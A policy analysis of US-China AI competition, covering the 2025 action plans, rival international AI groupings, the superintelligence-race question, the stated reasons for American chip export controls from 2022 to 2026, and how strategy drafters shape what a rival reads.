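The American and Chinese AI action plans came out three days apart. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action plans* collected American reactions. Graham Brookie, a vice president at the council, wrote that the timing was "no coincidence".

Both dates have ordinary explanations, however. In January 2025 Trump gave officials 180 days to write an action plan, so it was due on 22 July, and the White House published it on the 23rd. Premier Li Qiang announced the Chinese plan on 26 July at the World AI Conference, a regular event in Shanghai that takes months to organise. Drafting and clearing a thirteen-point international programme takes longer than the three days between the two announcements. Brookie could still be partly right, because Chinese officials had known for six months that an American plan was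 coming and could have prepared a contrast to it.

The plans also differ so much in subject that neither looks like an answer to the other:

| | American plan | Chinese plan |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy | International governance, standards and cooperation |
| Use at home | Test sites where companies can try AI under lighter rules | AI in factories, health care and farming |
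| Spread abroad | Packages of American technology for countries that align their export controls | Open-source models, help for developing countries, and a proposed new organisation |
| Safety | Named agencies test for particular dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons | General calls for risk assessment and graded controls |

The two texts also differ in standing and audience. Yet Just Security found the two countries converging, as both wanted AI in wide use at home, promoted exports and open-source models, and ranked safety below growth. The convergence could be imitation. In the Atlantic Council collection, Kenton Thibaut noted that the American offer of complete technology packages resembled what the Chinese company Huawei had long been selling. It could equally be that both governments were responding to the same economic problem, since a country that has good models has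 reason to get people to use them.

Just Security did see one American influence on the Chinese text, whose cooperative tone had hardened in opposition to American export controls and talk of dominance. But that influence came from years of American conduct rather than from the three-day-old American plan. Thibaut likewise traced the Chinese proposals to a strategy that went back years. No drafter on either side is known to have named the other plan as a reason for writing.

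The American commentators mostly distrusted China's cooperative language. Brookie thought Beijing wanted to replace the existing international order with one centred on state control. Iria Puyosa thought the promise of an "orderly and free flow of data" probably meant the state would keep control of the data. In the same collection, Mark Scott saw room for common technical standards and shared data on public health. Chinese data law somewhat supports Puyosa's reading. Brookie's is harder to test because it would fit almost any Chinese proposal for an international body.

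### Xiao Qian's reading

In her September 2025 article, Xiao, of Tsinghua University, wrote mostly about domestic policy. She recognised the rivalry and noted that Biden had also wanted to keep America's technological lead, but she did not raise similar suspicions from the Chinese side.

Xiao began with deregulation, focusing on the proposal to steer federal money away from states with restrictive AI laws. She then described the push for data centres and electricity, including the $500 billion in private investment promised for the Stargate project, and the use of tariffs to bring chipmaking back to the United States. She spent about two paragraphs on military uses.

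Xiao attributed much of the plan to the "tech right", her term for conservative Silicon Valley entrepreneurs and investors who favour free markets and dislike "woke culture". Sacks, one of the plan's main drafters, had come from venture capital. Xiao got some details wrong, such as calling Kratsios the former chief executive of Scale AI when he had been a managing director, but her main point agrees with what Transformer found independently about the companies around the White House.

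If she is right, much of the American plan would have appeared even if China had had no AI industry. It would still have included proposals for fewer rules, faster building permits and chatbots without progressive politics, though the opening line about global dominance might have been different. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was in Shanghai when the plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting had said the line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. That is a single remark, but it describes how a text written for domestic readers could feed a spiral by weakening the rival's moderates.

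### Rival partnerships in 2026

In a dispute the following year, each side was plainly reacting to the other. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the organisation Li had proposed, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that it aims to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", and that the UN Secretary-General attended the ceremony. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela among the founders, but also Brazil and Serbia, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries.

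The United States had its own grouping, whose members had signed a text committing them to "trusted partnership", fair competition and cooperation on the minerals, energy and chips that AI requires. The text appears in the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

In August, ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reported that the Shanghai organisation had grown to 38 members in a month, and that Washington was drafting a letter telling 35 countries they could not belong to both camps. When a journalist asked about the letter on 19 August, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian replied that all countries have the right to choose their partners and urged everyone to drop the "zero-sum mentality", according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026).

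The tests work much better here than for the plans of 2025. The letter was reportedly aimed at membership of "duplicative initiatives", and Lin was answering a question about that letter. But only part of Lin's reply was new, because the call to respect "digital sovereignty" repeated a position paper that China had released at the United Nations in July, before news of the letter broke.

Washington's motive is less clear. American officials may have feared that sensitive technology would leak through countries with ties to both groups, or they may have wanted the customers. Governments could in principle join both groups, just as many belong to overlapping trade agreements. A rule against double membership would force them to choose, so each member one group gained would be lost to the other.

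### Three explanations for the rivalry

Someone who has established that one government reacted to another still has to explain why they keep competing. Three explanations are common, and they predict different things:

| Main cause | What to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Misperception | Better information calms policy, and restraint by one side brings restraint from the other | Competition stays the same after both sides correct their mistakes |
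| A real conflict of aims | Rivals compete even when they understand each other well, above all over things they can't both have | One side gives up an advantage once it feels safe |
| Domestic politics | Race language follows elections, budgets and fights over regulation, and people use it for opposite policies | The language rises and falls with what the rival does |

Misperception explains the false reports of 2017 and 2018 well, but explains less well why the idea of a race grew stronger after Triolo, Goodrich and Allen published their corrections. Perhaps too few officials read the corrections. But China's models also improved a great deal in the years that followed, so some of the later alarm was better founded.

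In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications*, Qi (2026), who teaches international relations at Peking University, argues that the two countries' aims conflict. Qi writes that their military competition in AI is "not simply" a security dilemma, because each hopes to use the technology to change the status quo in its own favour, not merely preserve it. This is a striking admission from a Chinese scholar, since China officially says it doesn't seek an AI arms race. Qi thinks that the result could be worse than an ordinary security dilemma, and that both countries could "win the race but lose security".

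But wanting an advantage doesn't make a state expansionist, and Qi doesn't say whether either country would stop competing if it felt safe. Qi also blames a lack of trust and poor communication for some of the competition, which fits the misperception account. The two causes can operate together. China and the United States may each want military superiority in the western Pacific, which only one of them can have, and still overestimate how fast the other is moving.

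Domestic politics best explains how American companies and officials talk about the AI race, which they have used to argue for and against selling chips, and for more spending and less regulation. It explains the Chinese military's tenders less well, since no election or public lobbying campaign prompts a request for software to find submarines. Chinese ministries and companies do compete for money and favour, but mostly out of public view, so a comparison based on public sources will make American policy look more political than Chinese policy.

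### Is China racing towards superintelligence?

The three explanations differ most over superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Many Americans believe China is trying to build it first. If they are right, the two countries have a real conflict, because whichever builds it first might gain a lasting advantage. Otherwise, Americans are misreading China, and people who benefit from the misreading are encouraging it.

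Public evidence mostly suggests that Beijing has not made superintelligence a national goal. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers wanted general-purpose AI for industry and public services, not AGI. He said Chinese companies were competing towards different goals, which were cheaper models, wider use, and AI in robots and vehicles. Transformer notes that the "AI Plus" opinions don't mention AGI or superintelligence, and that the five-year plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring "development paths" for general AI. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, is also closer in meaning to "general-purpose AI" and sounds less dramatic than the English one.

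Spending is consistent with this. Chan reported that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Comparing one company with four exaggerates the gap, but Microsoft's $80 billion in 2025 was still more than four times Alibaba's yearly average. The Chinese government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a state programme on the American scale would require.

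Chan's own testimony reveals a weakness in this evidence. Chinese laboratories lack advanced chips and capital, so their modest spending may reflect those shortages rather than a lack of ambition, and they might join the race if the shortages eased. Chan describes China's drive to make its own chips as "Manhattan Project-like", and success there would remove part of the constraint. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI have all said that they want to build AGI. A secret state programme is also possible, though its data centres and chip purchases would be hard to hide.

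*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Matthew Rendall and his co-authors point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons research. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people linked to the United States had built and promoted almost all of the story about a Chinese race for superintelligence. They also compare the technology lobby to earlier groups that had privileged information and a stake in exaggerating foreign threats. Ó hÉigeartaigh also worked on the research behind Transformer's article, so these sources are not fully independent. Chan's testimony covers different subjects and supports them.

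Rendall and his co-authors worry that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it is already racing. If Beijing did start a programme to race, many in Washington would take it as proof that they had been right. To find out whether these Americans had predicted the race or helped to start it, historians would need to know what Chinese officials had been preparing beforehand and what the programme's drafters said they feared.

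## Reading the reasons given for export controls

American policy is partly responsible for the shortage of advanced chips that may be holding Chinese laboratories back. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department imposed controls that stopped most sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines for making them. It gave military reasons, but Chinese officials saw an attempt to hold their country back. Export controls are easier to check than most strategies because the government has to publish legal rules specifying exactly what companies may not sell.

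### Reason, text and effect

The check compares the stated reason for a control with the text of the rule and the effects that officials could have foreseen when they issued it. Effects that nobody foresaw are not evidence of what the officials wanted.

If the stated reason is the real one, the rule should cover what that reason requires and little else. Suppose a government says it is banning sales of a chip because a rival's navy puts it in torpedoes. A ban on sales to torpedo factories and their suppliers would fit that reason better than a ban on sales to everyone in the country, including hospitals. A government that chooses the broader ban may have another aim, such as weakening the rival's economy, or it may be unable to tell a hospital supplier from a front company for the navy. So the reader also has to ask whether a narrower rule would have worked.

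Gaps in an export control also help readers judge the reason given for it. If a rule meant to keep a chip from a rival's navy leaves the navy an easy way to get it, either the drafters missed the gap or the military reason was less urgent than they claimed.

### What the October 2022 rule covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, described them as "targeted updates" in its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). It gave fuller reasons in the legal text, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Besides weapons design, it cited faster military planning, autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. It also quoted an intelligence assessment that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within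 a decade.

The drafters then explained why narrower rules no longer worked. Earlier controls on Americans' activities generally applied only when a person knew that the work would contribute to a forbidden use. China's policy of military-civil fusion made it harder to know whether work would contribute to such a use.

| Part of the rule | Stated reason | What the text does | Foreseeable effect |
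|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | The Chinese military uses them to plan operations and design weapons | Requires a licence for any buyer in China and presumes refusal | Commercial AI laboratories lose the same chips |
| Chip factories | Advanced chips go into missiles and other weapons | Presumes refusal for Chinese-owned factories above a set technical level, but judges foreign-owned ones case by case | Chinese makers of phone and computer chips fall behind foreign competitors |
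| American staff | They often can't know the final use | Requires a licence to support those factories | American engineers leave Chinese companies |

The technical threshold for ordinary processors was 16 or 14 nanometres, a measure of how finely a factory can make circuits. Phones and laptops had used such chips for years. The drafters also wrote that China's ability to make them "indigenously" would be contrary to American interests, and did not limit this to military production. Kot quotes two export control experts, Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf, who concluded that Washington now saw this capability itself as a security risk, whatever its use.

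The rule also contains a small translation problem. It says China had announced its intent to become "the world leader in AI by 2030", but in a press release from the same office on the same day, an assistant secretary said "a world leader". The goal in the 2017 plan can be translated as becoming either "a" or "the" major innovation centre. The military grounds for the rule don't depend on either claim.

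The rule didn't cover older kinds of chip, which make up most of the market, and a temporary licence let foreign companies continue some work in China on products for use elsewhere. It also didn't stop Chinese companies from renting the banned chips in data centres abroad. That gap is hard to reconcile with either a total blockade or an urgent military threat.

### "As large of a lead as possible"

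Three weeks before the rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave a different kind of reason. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), he said that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of competitors. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

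A military reason for export controls can have a limit, such as keeping a particular chip out of missiles, but if the aim is to keep the largest possible lead, any Chinese progress is a reason to tighten them. Sullivan also praised the chip restrictions on Russia for showing that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries", beyond their preventive use. Russia had just invaded Ukraine, but a Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether the US might use controls the same way against China.

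American officials themselves connected Sullivan's speech to the export controls. According to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls on Semiconductor and Supercomputer Items* (2022), the Commerce Department told a public briefing on 13 October that the controls reflected Sullivan's new approach, and quoted his phrase. Covington, another American law firm, described the rules as a new approach to "technology containment" in *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022). Lawyers who advise exporters have no reason to repeat Beijing's arguments, and their clients pay them to understand what the government is doing.

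### The assurances

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in a speech at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 30 November 2022 that the United States was not seeking to decouple from China. *Raimondo Spells Out Biden's Strategy for Competing with China* (Ambrose, 2022) reports that she also repeated the aim of keeping "as large a lead as possible" and applied it to biotechnology and clean energy as well as computing. Ten weeks earlier, Sullivan had named all three fields as important but had used the phrase only about technologies such as chips. Raimondo's broader use extended the aim to solar panels and batteries, where the military case is much weaker.

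American analysts could still find the speech reassuring. *Biden's China Economic Strategy Takes Shape, but Tensions Remain*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, welcomed the confident tone and interpreted the speech as making openness the default and export controls the exception.

In *Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen* (April 2023), Yellen said that the security measures were not designed to "stifle China's economic and technological modernization" or to gain an economic advantage, and that they would be "narrowly scoped". She conceded that they might have economic effects. A week later, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, Sullivan denied that the chip controls amounted to the technology blockade that Beijing described.

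These assurances were easy to give. The Commerce Department could have backed them by promising licences to Chinese hospitals or carmakers that accepted inspections, at the risk of letting some chips reach the army. Instead it tightened the controls in October 2023, six months after Yellen spoke.

### The Chinese reading

The day after the rule came out, Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony. In December China complained to the World Trade Organization. In March 2023 Xi Jinping spoke of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" by Western countries led by the United States. Chinese scholars commonly use the term 科技遏制, "technological containment", for the same policy.

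China Daily's readers had access to fair summaries of the American assurances. The newspaper quoted Raimondo's statement on decoupling, along with her promise to reform export controls "aggressively". In the same newspaper, *Yellen opposes China 'decoupling'* (Heng, 2023) gave Yellen's assurance in its headline and noted that she was also "maintaining an aggressive approach".

For advanced chips and AI, containment was a reasonable inference. The rule covered civilian buyers by default and treated Chinese production as a problem in itself, and officials linked it to the goal of having the largest possible lead. An analyst in Beijing who relied only on the stated military grounds would have expected many more licences for civilian companies than the text allowed.

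The broader claim, that Washington wanted to stop China's economy from growing, has much less support. A government with that aim would hardly have left most chips and most other trade unrestricted. Yellen put trade between the two countries at over $700 billion in 2021. American critics also sometimes blurred the two claims. One analyst quoted by Kot thought the controls would "openly block China's path to become an advanced economic peer", which would be a serious harm but not economic collapse.

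The containment reading can also be right about the effect of the controls but wrong about the motive. American officials who sincerely feared the Chinese army, and saw no way to keep chips from it without keeping them from everyone in China, would have written much the same rule as officials who wanted to dominate the industry.

### Kot's explanation

Kot's thesis explains how a government could reach that point. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's civilian use from its military use, and it is usually treated as a property of the technology itself. Kot also considers how far private companies in the country that owns the technology have to serve the state's aims, and how closely civilian and military industry work together there. The same chip is more worrying in a country where the army can easily get it from a private company.

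On this account, American policy changed as China's economy changed:

| Period | How Washington saw Chinese buyers | American policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s to 1971 | Any trade would help the army | Near-total embargo |
| 1980s | A stronger Chinese army was useful against the Soviet Union | Sales of dual-use technology and some military equipment |
| 1990s to mid-2010s | Civilian and military buyers seemed separable | Easy sales to civilians, strict limits for the military |
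| Late 2010s onwards | Civilian and military buyers were hard to separate | Longer blacklists, then controls on the whole country |

In the third period, American export controls distinguished between civilian and military sales to China. From 1996, American companies could sell computers without a licence to Chinese civilian buyers up to a limit of 7,000 units on a scale of theoretical speed, but the limit for military buyers was 2,000. A 2007 rule confirmed the general policy of approving exports for civilian uses and refusing those that would directly and significantly help the army. As late as 2020, about $22.6 billion of American exports to China involved dual-use technology subject to controls, and 98 per cent of that was exported without a licence.

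Kot suggests that American confidence in the distinction came partly from wishful thinking. In the 1990s China's state companies were turning into corporations, and Western commentators expected the country to become steadily more liberal. They overlooked how much control the state had kept.

The main evidence for the later change is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Kot counted the Chinese entries by the reason given:

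| Reason for listing | May 2019 | March 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military use in China | 132 | 712 | 580 |
| Diversion to Russia | 2 | 132 | 130 |
| Diversion elsewhere | 48 | 139 | 91 |
| Human rights | 0 | 76 | 76 |

Military use accounts for about two thirds of the increase. By April 2025 China had 1,065 entries, almost as many as Russia with 1,083, although Russia was fighting a major war. The United Arab Emirates came third with 185. Kot argues that adding names one by one came to look hopeless, so Washington began restricting the whole country instead.

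The timing fits, but these are counts of American decisions, so they would rise if more Chinese companies worked for the army or if Washington became more suspicious of the same companies. The justifications mention "military-civil fusion" for only 175 companies, about a sixth of the Chinese total, and "military modernization" for at least 471 entries. The surge began in May 2019 with the telecommunications company Huawei, and the official reason for that entry was breaking American sanctions on Iran. Kot thinks the Trump administration also wanted leverage in trade talks.

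Evidence from China is mixed. According to official figures, fewer than 3.5 per cent of relevant civilian companies took part in military development and production in 2016. But a CSET study of contracts from 2020 found that private technology companies made up about 61 per cent of the army's known AI suppliers. Both can be true, since a small share of a huge private sector can make up most of an army's suppliers in one field. The CSET figure matters more for American decisions about AI chips, while the official figure matters more for decisions about Chinese companies in general.

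American officials have also struggled to classify individual companies. In January 2021, the Pentagon put the phone maker Xiaomi on a list of Chinese military companies. Its evidence included a state award to Xiaomi's founder. Xiaomi sued, a judge suspended the designation, and the Pentagon then took the company off the list. Some analysts suspect that the Pentagon removed the company to avoid revealing secret intelligence in court, so the case doesn't prove that Xiaomi had no military ties.

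Sullivan has since written in *Foreign Affairs* that China has "no meaningful separation between the military and civilian realms". If that is true, no narrower rule could have worked, and the breadth of the 2022 controls is not evidence of their motive. But the contract evidence supports a weaker claim, that the separation is poor in AI. Sullivan also gave a different reason in September 2022, when he argued for the largest possible lead because the chips were important and did not mention how hard it was to tell Chinese companies apart.

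### The limits of one case

Kot acknowledges the thesis's biggest weakness, which is that it studies only one government's policy towards one rival. Hostility might explain everything it finds, because a government that fears a rival will restrict trade with it and will also tend to see that rival's companies as arms of the state. During the Korean War, for example, American officials did not try to separate Chinese civilians from soldiers. Western tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which have little military use, also suggest that something besides distinguishability affects trade policy.

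To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need two periods when Washington was equally hostile to China but found Chinese companies easier to tell apart in one than in the other. If controls were looser when the companies were easier to tell apart, distinguishability mattered. Kot doubts that two such periods exist. Kot also treats distinguishability as partly a matter of interpretation, which makes it even harder to measure separately from fear.

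The thesis also leaves out how China sees American companies. Chinese planners studied the close ties between American industry and the Pentagon when they designed military-civil fusion, so they probably also find it hard to separate the two. If both governments think this way, each will treat the other's commercial successes as military ones.

Kot's account is still useful because it suggests what might change the controls. If Washington acts from fear of diversion, it should relax the controls once it can reliably check where chips go. If it wants the largest lead for its own sake, better checks will make no difference. Neither government has tried such checks on a large scale.

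### The H20, July and August 2025

In 2025 the Trump administration justified a decision about the H20 chip with a reason that Yellen had ruled out. The American company Nvidia had designed the H20 to be weak enough to sell in China under the existing rules.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The administration blocks H20 sales, citing possible use by the Chinese military |
| Mid-July | It reverses the decision, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explains why on the television channel CNBC |
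| 28 July | Leading Democratic senators write to Lutnick to express "grave concerns" |
| 31 July | China's cyberspace regulator summons Nvidia over alleged "backdoor safety risks" |
| August | Nvidia agrees to give the US government a share of its H20 revenue from China, and Chinese agencies tell companies not to buy |

Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* quotes Lutnick as saying that the United States would not sell China its best, second-best or third-best chip. He said it would sell the fourth best, and enough of them that Chinese developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack".

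The H20 had not changed between April and July, so the military risk was presumably the same, but Washington now saw a benefit in selling it. Miller's *Trump wants China "addicted" to Nvidia chips. Beijing has other ideas* puts the payment to the government at 15 per cent of revenue. That payment would do nothing to keep the chips away from the army. A Chinese reader could fairly conclude that commercial advantage was now part of the policy. But Lutnick served a different president from Yellen, and his remark can't show that she had been insincere two years earlier.

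Lutnick was speaking to Americans, many of whom thought the sale was a gift to China. Americans often say customers are "addicted" to a product they can't give up. But his talk of getting Chinese customers addicted to an inferior foreign product was bound to remind some Chinese people of the opium trade. British merchants sold enormous quantities of opium in China in the early nineteenth century, and American traders sold it too. When the official Lin Zexu destroyed their stocks in 1839, Britain went to war, and the treaty that followed opened Chinese ports and gave Hong Kong to Britain. Chinese schoolchildren learn that this war began the country's "century of humiliation".

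The *Financial Times*, as summarised by Engadget, reported that Chinese officials found Lutnick's statements "insulting" and looked for ways to discourage purchases. The cyberspace regulator told large companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to stop new H20 orders until it had finished a security review. The economic planning ministry asked companies not to buy any Nvidia chips. Engadget's account doesn't mention opium, so the connection is an inference from history, and officials could have been insulted by "fourth best" alone.

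### Offence, self-reliance or back doors

China had other reasons to turn the chips down. It had been trying to replace foreign chips for at least a decade, and Engadget describes the agencies as intensifying an existing effort. Every H20 that Alibaba didn't buy was a possible order for Huawei, which makes a Chinese alternative.

The security worry had some basis too. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reported that the regulator cited American lawmakers' call for tracking features in chips sold abroad. Two congressmen had introduced such a bill in May, but it had not moved through Congress, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Still, if Chinese lawmakers had proposed tracking devices in equipment sold to America, the US government would probably have wanted an inspection too.

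The test used on the American rule also applies to the Chinese instructions. Fear of back doors in the H20 explains a pause in H20 orders, but it explains less well why the planning ministry wanted companies to avoid all Nvidia chips, unless officials suspected every model. The desire for self-reliance explains both instructions, which could be expected to help Chinese chipmakers. In September the regulator reportedly told companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. That also suggests a lasting policy rather than a quarrel over one remark.

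Lutnick's words probably affected the timing and tone of Beijing's response. Chinese technology companies wanted the chips, and Nvidia expected to sell them hundreds of thousands more, so officials who favoured domestic chips had opponents to persuade. An American minister's open statement that the aim was dependence gave them a very good argument. If the chance that Beijing would discourage purchases that summer was 80 per cent without the remark and 90 per cent with it, then the chance that the remark made the difference is one in nine, by the same arithmetic as for one plan causing another.

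Unnamed officials may also have had a reason to stress the insult, since it let them blame Washington for a decision that hurt China's own companies. Politer language probably would not have sold the chips, but the language probably did have some effect.

### The dispute over copied models

By the autumn of 2026 Washington was giving economic as well as military reasons for export controls. In September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "distillation" on an industrial scale. This means sending huge numbers of questions to someone else's model and training your own on the answers, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch.

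Mao Ning replied on 9 September that she had not read the reports but that China's progress came from self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). This didn't answer the accusation, because a company can do a great deal of original research and still copy a competitor's answers.

In October the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI and imposed sanctions over the alleged theft of trade secrets. Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry called the order to agencies a typical case of "overstretching the concept of national security". That criticism fits the 2022 chip rule better. The order is a narrow precaution to keep the government's own files out of a rival's software, and the stated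 reason covers nearly everything it does. The theft sanctions are harder to judge without the evidence, but a court could in principle examine the property claim behind them. The ministry also asked Washington to use the two countries' new AI dialogue.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

On 19 November 2026 Washington closed a gap in its 2022 export controls. Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of a standard measure of processing power. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than a leading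 laboratory uses to train a new model. Unless the buyer is American-owned, the rule also requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk of diversion.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions. This fits the text closely, since renting a chip in Malaysia is as useful for training a model as owning one in Shanghai. But it doesn't explain why the restrictions were imposed in 2022. Morrison Foerster describes the larger purpose as limiting Chinese companies' ability to build the most advanced AI "for military and civilian purposes", which is much broader than anything Yellen had admitted.

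One exemption suggests more about American aims than the announcement does. Chinese companies may still use the data centres for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people, if the operators report it. Washington therefore thinks it can separate at least one civilian use from military ones, despite Sullivan's claim that China has no meaningful separation between them. The exemption is evidence against the idea that the United States wants to damage every Chinese technology business. But a government trying to hold back China's most advanced models, including those with no military purpose, would also be expected to allow it.

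EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry had warned of unspecified countermeasures and that a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, had said China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights. A government that wants its own chip industry, and needs foreign computing power until it has one, would object to the rule even after telling companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, as Chinese agencies did in 2025. An American might see a contradiction in this, and American officials would have misread China's refusal of Nvidia's H20 chip if they took it as a sign that China no longer needed American technology.

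## Drafting a strategy that a rival will read

Howard Lutnick made his remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology in a television interview, where nobody could edit it first. A written strategy goes through months of drafts, so its writers can choose which sentences a rival will be able to quote, although they can't control how the rival interprets them. They have to decide whether to name the rival, set limits on their own aims, leave out messages for voters, and provide a translation. They also have to decide how precisely to define their terms and which actions should accompany the text.

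### What drafters can choose

Naming a rival helps a government's own staff. A planner who knows that the likely opponent is China will buy anti-ship missiles rather than desert vehicles, and legislators and allies can see what the money is for. But naming the rival also gives hawks in its capital a sentence to quote. Leaving the name out achieves little, though, when everyone can guess it, as American readers did with Hegseth's AI memorandum. A drafter can also describe the conduct the government wants to prevent, such as attacks on power grids, so that a country planning no such attack can conclude that the passage isn't about it.

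Stated limits on a government's aims give a worried reader something to hold it to and give moderates on the other side an argument. They may also constrain a later government or disappoint allies who hoped for more. Their value depends largely on whether an outsider could tell that the government had broken its word. "We do not seek dominance in AI" is compatible with almost any conduct, while a breach of "We will not use AI to attack civilian power grids in peacetime" would be much easier to recognize, although a secret one might go unnoticed for years.

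Exact definitions help a rival know what to expect, but they can also reveal military plans. Vague terms avoid that risk, and agencies that disagree can all agree to them. A vague term may therefore reflect a compromise at home, but a foreign reader who doesn't know this assumes the worst meaning.

A government can put its promises to voters in a speech and its policy towards a rival in a plainer document. This would make it easier for foreign analysts to identify the sentences that officials are supposed to apply, but they will still read the speech and may decide that it is the candid version. Private assurances through diplomats avoid trouble with voters, but for that reason a government risks little by giving or breaking them.

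An official translation saves foreign readers from having to choose between "a" and "the", a choice that divided translators of China's 2017 plan. But the government may be tempted to soften the text, as China's defence ministry did with its *Terminator* warning, and a rival that compares the versions may suspect a trick. China Military's *Regular Press Conference of the Ministry of National Defense* (2026), an English transcript, carries a note that the Chinese text prevails if the two differ. The site posted the transcript 15 days after the event, when foreign reporters would already have chosen their own English words. A translation is most useful if it is published with the original and explains the difficult terms.

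### The US defence strategy of January 2026

On 23 January 2026, two weeks after signing the AI memorandum, Hegseth issued the US Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy*. It barely mentions AI, but it is a useful test of softer language. The strategy calls for deterring China "through strength, not confrontation". It says that the American goal "is not to dominate China; nor is it to strangle or humiliate them", and that a "decent peace" is possible without regime change. It also promises more contact between the two militaries.

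American officials had given similar assurances in private, according to CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration's New National Defense Strategy Say About China?*, but recent strategies had not included them. Publishing them carried some political risk, because opponents at home could now call the administration weak, and that risk made the assurances slightly more credible.

The strategy also commits the department to a "strong denial defense" along the First Island Chain, which includes Japan, Taiwan and parts of the Philippines. Denial means deterring an attack by making sure it would fail, rather than by threatening punishment afterwards. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Defense Strategy Prioritizes Western Hemisphere. Where Does that Leave the Pacific?* pointed out that the public version doesn't define "denial defense". A Chinese planner can't tell whether it means only mines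 and short-range missiles on the islands, which would threaten an invasion fleet but not Chinese cities, or also includes strikes on bases in mainland China. The strategy makes the second meaning more plausible by adding that American forces would keep the ability to carry out "devastating strikes" anywhere in the world.

The word "balance" also appears in two senses. One passage describes a balance of power that would let everyone in the region live in peace, and another calls for a "favorable balance of military power", which means an American advantage. An editor who read the draft from a Chinese official's point of view would have caught this.

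Other passages are plainly written for Americans. CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers* counted 47 references to President Trump in the strategy and compared its tone to a political rally's. Lawfare quotes the closing promise that the department will be ready "if our gracious offer is spurned". Trump's supporters may like the swagger, but it makes the offer of peace sound like an ultimatum.

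### How China replied

The Chinese defence ministry's replies to the US strategies of 2022 and 2026 differ clearly in tone. Jiang Chenglong's *China expresses firm opposition to US' defense strategy smears* (2022) reported the first reply, and Xinhua's *US urged to take objective, rational perception of China* (2026) reported the second.

| | Reply of 4 November 2022 | Reply of 29 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
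| Formal step | "Solemn representations", a diplomatic protest | No protest reported |
| Main complaint | The strategy "smeared" China's normal military development | Attempts to contain China are "doomed to fail" |
| Use of American words | Calls the countries behind "integrated deterrence" the real "pacing challenge" | Tells Washington to stop saying one thing and doing the opposite |
| Offer | None reported | Willing to work for steady relations |

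The ministry's explanation hardly changed. *Defense ministry slams US report criticizing PLA development* (Jiang Chenglong, 2022) reports that in October 2022 the ministry attributed the White House's National Security Strategy, a broader document, to misunderstanding and miscalculation. In 2026 it still wanted the United States to adopt an "objective and rational" view of China. The ministry blames American perceptions whatever the American text contains, so this part of its replies is weak evidence of what Chinese officials think.

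Commentators were more suspicious than the ministry. China Daily's *World will pay higher volatility bill for cost-benefit calibration of US defense* (2026) compared the two defence strategies and concluded that Washington wanted to keep its hegemony at a lower cost. As evidence, it cited Trump's promise to raise military spending from $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion.

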